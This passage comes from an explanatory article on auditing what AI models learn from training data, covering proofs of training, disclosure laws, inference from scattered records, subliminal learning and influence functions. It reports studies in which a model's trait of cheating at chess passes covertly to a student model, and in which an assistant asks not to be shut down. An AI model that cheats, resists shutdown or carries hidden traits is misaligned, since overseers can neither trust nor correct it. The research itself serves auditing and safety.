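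The obstacle is proving training at scale. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a small recommender system and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed to run on phones. Proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At 328 seconds per image, proving a single pass over a million images would take one machine about ten years. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets, and the cheapest training run within one percentage point of normal accuracy cost $282 to prove.

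*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models by proving only the training of an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stays fixed. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step on texts of 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof is a few megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The commitment also covers the data's source and licence. A secure processor can optionally certify which code ran, but then the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer as well as the mathematics.

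Such a proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it can't show what data the public model was trained on. If the clinical company started from an open-weight model already trained on the patient's letter, it could still prove that its own fine-tuning didn't use the letter.

A proof also cannot verify that the data the company feeds in is truthful. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that these techniques can certify that an output came from running a given program on a given input, and that a file came from a particular source, but not that the file's contents are true. A company could remove the names from stolen letters, commit to the result under an innocent description, and produce a valid proof.

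### Open data and disclosure laws

Publishing the whole dataset makes most of these steps unnecessary. Ai2 did this for OLMo, so anyone can search the data for a text without asking permission. Outsiders can also repeat parts of the training, as the twin study did, to confirm that the published data produced the model. But a company can't publish hospital letters, and most developers treat their datasets as trade secrets.

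Current law requires much less. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must post a high-level summary that addresses 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law doesn't require a list of individual works. It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

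The AI company xAI disputes even this duty. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so the duty remains in force.

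Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has similarly required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual documents. The rule might not cover a model built only for clinical work, since it applies only to general-purpose models.

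The patient might learn from either kind of summary that the company used "licensed clinical records, 2015 to 2022". She would then know whom to ask, but not whether her letter was among the records, and she would have to trust the company's description. Neither law requires the company to publish a root along with the summary. Doing so would cost almost nothing, reveal none of the company's sources to competitors, and let a court or regulator check later that the dataset the company hands over is the one it committed to.

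## Why the full training data does not show what was learned

Suppose the clinical company did publish a root before anyone complained, and an auditor has the complete dataset and has checked it against that root. He searches for the patient's letter and for any other record that states her diagnosis, and finds neither. Unless his search missed a reworded copy, this shows that the company did not train on her letter. But the model may still have learned that she has HIV, because a fact can be inferred from many records together even if none of them states it. One file might show how often she visits a certain clinic, another which blood tests she has, and a third which common drugs her doctors avoid.

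### A city that no record identifies

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can work out such a fact during training. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and wrote 25,225 short records of the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. No record identified the city a code stood for. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city it was paired with, and each distance contained a random error of up to 200 kilometres.

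An exact distance from a known city places the coded city on a circle around it. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third shows which is right. But with errors this large, telling Paris from its neighbours takes many records.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the records in a single pass, then asked it which city each code stood for, without showing it any records or letting it reason in writing. Ten models fine-tuned this way named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. The models could also answer questions that depended on the city's identity. When asked to pick a common food of the coded city from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 percent.

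GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it predicted new records of the kind it had trained on no better than GPT-3.5 did, but it was better at answering questions about the hidden fact. An auditor who measured only loss on such records would have missed this difference. The researchers are cautious about attributing GPT-4's advantage to size, because OpenAI may have designed and fine-tuned the two models differently.

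Having a model read the data is not a reliable substitute for training it on the data. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was given up to 200 relevant records in its prompt instead of being trained on them. An auditor who used the same model to read samples of the data could have missed what it would learn from training on them.

The experiment made the inference easier than it would be with real hospital files. Every record had a code name that the model could attach what it learned to, and the cities were famous. When the right answer was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul. In a harder task without code names, the models did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying two arithmetic rules behind a set of numbers.

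Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that it had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then trained a second model without any sentence that their filter matched to both halves of a learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The second model still got about 400 of the 660 right. This doesn't prove that it pieced each fact together from hints, because the filter probably missed some unusual names and a model can guess some facts from related ones. But it does show that an auditor who searches the training data for a fact and doesn't find it can't conclude that the model lacks the fact.

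### Behaviour that the data do not describe

Models can also infer how they behave. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. The models could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later training data. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps perfect records of its own data may therefore still lack the earlier data it needs to explain what the model learned.

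Sometimes training changes a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data. In a 2025 experiment described in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give birds their 19th-century names began to act as if it came from that century. Someone checking the training data would have found only bird names, with no examples of the wider behaviour.

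How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models to behave in a certain way in one subject, then measured how often they did so in that subject and in others. The two rates were closely related, and the relationship was much the same across model families and sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly raised or lowered both rates together. But when the researchers fine-tuned only the later layers, unsafe behaviour remained strong in the original subject and appeared less often in others. A dataset alone therefore does not determine how a model will behave on subjects outside it.

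### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported a case that is even harder to find by searching the training data. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They removed any explicit reference to the animal from the output and fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student sometimes became fond of the animal too, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

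The student picked up the teacher's preference when both came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote the numbers for a Qwen student. The proposed explanation is that the teacher's weights differ slightly from the base model's, and this difference affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. When a student starts from the same base model and learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it picks up part of the preference. A student with different starting weights can learn to imitate the same numbers in another way, without picking up the preference.

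Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more than simple preferences can pass through in this way:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a text | Answers to ordinary instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such prompts | 0% with men's names |
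| Cheating in a computer chess game | Number sequences | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

In the letter-counting experiment, the training data excluded every prompt and answer containing words related to counting letters or spelling. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts did not improve. For the other two tasks, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position, not only from the token the teacher chose. In another experiment, the student learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network only when it was trained on these probabilities. When training uses the probabilities, an auditor would need them in the verified dataset, because the text alone would be incomplete.

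Later tests have weakened the rule that both models must have the same origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
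|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Each of these shares was well above chance, so a preference can pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one.

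These datasets do contain a trace of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, and in the Pythia models this preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect. But a person reading a table of those frequencies would not guess that the trait was a love of bears. An auditor needs a model to interpret the trace. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the change in the student's weights, without using the data. It also cites earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the data by optimizing a prompt.

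The clinical company might have trained its model on letters written by another model that steers patients with HIV away from a certain drug. The company's model could have picked up the same tendency even if an auditor read every letter and found nothing wrong. With a good training record, the auditor could at least check which model wrote the letters and whether it shared a base model with the company's own.

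### Tracing an answer back to training records

An auditor with both the data and the weights can use training-data attribution to estimate how much each training record contributed to a suspicious answer. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and measure how the answer's probability changes, but this requires a separate training run for each record.

Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and researchers brought it to deep learning in 2017. If the auditor added one more copy of a record to the training data, the answer's log-probability would rise by about

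influence ≈ *g*(answer) · H⁻¹ *g*(record) / *N*

Here *g*(answer) and *g*(record) are the gradients of the model's loss on the answer and on the record, *N* is the number of training records, and H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures also used in the Inverse Hessian Attack. Removing a record reverses the sign.

Suppose a model has two weights and was trained on 1,000 records. Let *g*(answer) be (2, 1) and *g*(record) be (1, 3), and let the loss have a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Multiplying the record's gradient by H⁻¹ gives (0.1, 3), so the influence is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.0032. Another copy of the record would make the answer about 0.3 percent more probable. Nearly all of this increase comes from the second weight, because the loss is flatter in that direction, so the record can move that weight further.

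Like the Inverse Hessian Attack, the formula assumes that training has converged, which is rarely true of a language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore interpret the result more modestly, as how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit the record better while its other predictions and weights were kept close to their current values. That may differ from what retraining would produce.

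The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to compute. A method called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients, so that an auditor can store them and reuse them for many questions. With such shortcuts, researchers have reached quite large models:

- Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching at least 10 million text sequences for most of their experiments.
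- *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) covered the whole pretraining set of an eight-billion-parameter model, about 365 million examples.
- Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reached 70 billion parameters, but only for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

These methods produce a ranking for any answer, whether or not the ranking is right. To check several of them, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times and compared the predicted changes in loss on 50 test texts with the actual ones:

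| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is almost exact because it works backwards through the whole training run, so the auditor has to repeat that run. Training logs therefore have another use, because an auditor who can replay a company's fine-tuning can trace its effects far better than one who has only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a seven-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned mainly on biosecurity text. Removing the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest and retraining raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 percent at random.

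The faster methods have a mixed record. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain keyword search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

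Sindlinger and colleagues examined facts that their first model learned but their second, trained on filtered data, did not, so the removed sentences were clearly important. Even so, at most 26 percent of any method's ten top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method, about two thirds mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

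A ranking like this might be wrong, or the model might have relied on indirect evidence. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the second possibility on 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside every sentence that their filter identified as a direct example, then retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. Accuracy fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random on all 15 points, by a median of 12 percentage points. On the five points where they could compare the two, removing indirect evidence generally lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples.

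These models had only 67 million parameters, and a grammatical rule appears in far more of the text than one patient's diagnosis. Still, the retraining confirms that a model can depend on records an auditor would have no reason to search for.

### Larger models and more distant sources

In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, the training texts that most influenced a model's answer became less obviously related to it as models grew. In one answer they examined, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, one of the top texts was a scene from a novel in which a ship's lonely computer is about to lose its crew, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

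Influence was also spread over many texts. For the large model, a single sequence rarely changed an answer's log-probability by more than 0.1, and in the eight cases plotted, none changed it by as much as 1. With a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, but because the search covered millions of sequences, that 1 percent was still tens of thousands.

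It is less clear that the spread increases with size. In three of the published examples, the text highlighted for the small model had an influence of 0.68, 0.41 and 0.12, while the text highlighted for the large model had an influence of 0.13, 0.08 and 0.06. That fits a wider spread, but three examples are only a hint. The trend towards abstract sources has more support, but only from one family of models, and the researchers did not confirm it by retraining. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences models consistently across scale, which might seem to conflict with this trend. They could both be true if a dataset's overall effect stays similar while the top-ranked texts change.

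Abstract influence makes a ranking of training records harder for an auditor to use. If the clinical model reveals the patient's diagnosis and her letter ranks first, the auditor has a clear lead. But if the top records are thousands of letters about other people with similar prescriptions, the model may have made an ordinary medical inference, and no single record explains the disclosure.

### Which questions the data can answer

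An auditor with a complete, verified training dataset can check whether the letter or a close copy was in it, how many copies there were, and, if the company recorded its sources, who supplied them. This works better than any membership test, even for a routine letter that left no detectable trace in the weights.

The auditor has to test the model to find out whether it can recite the letter, reveals her diagnosis or steers her away from a drug. In principle, the data, the code and the starting weights together determine the finished model almost completely, but nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The auditor would have to run the training and then examine the model it produced.

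Having the dataset does make that examination more reliable, because the auditor knows for certain which records were used in training. The auditor can then run Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison with unseen patients on the clinical model itself.
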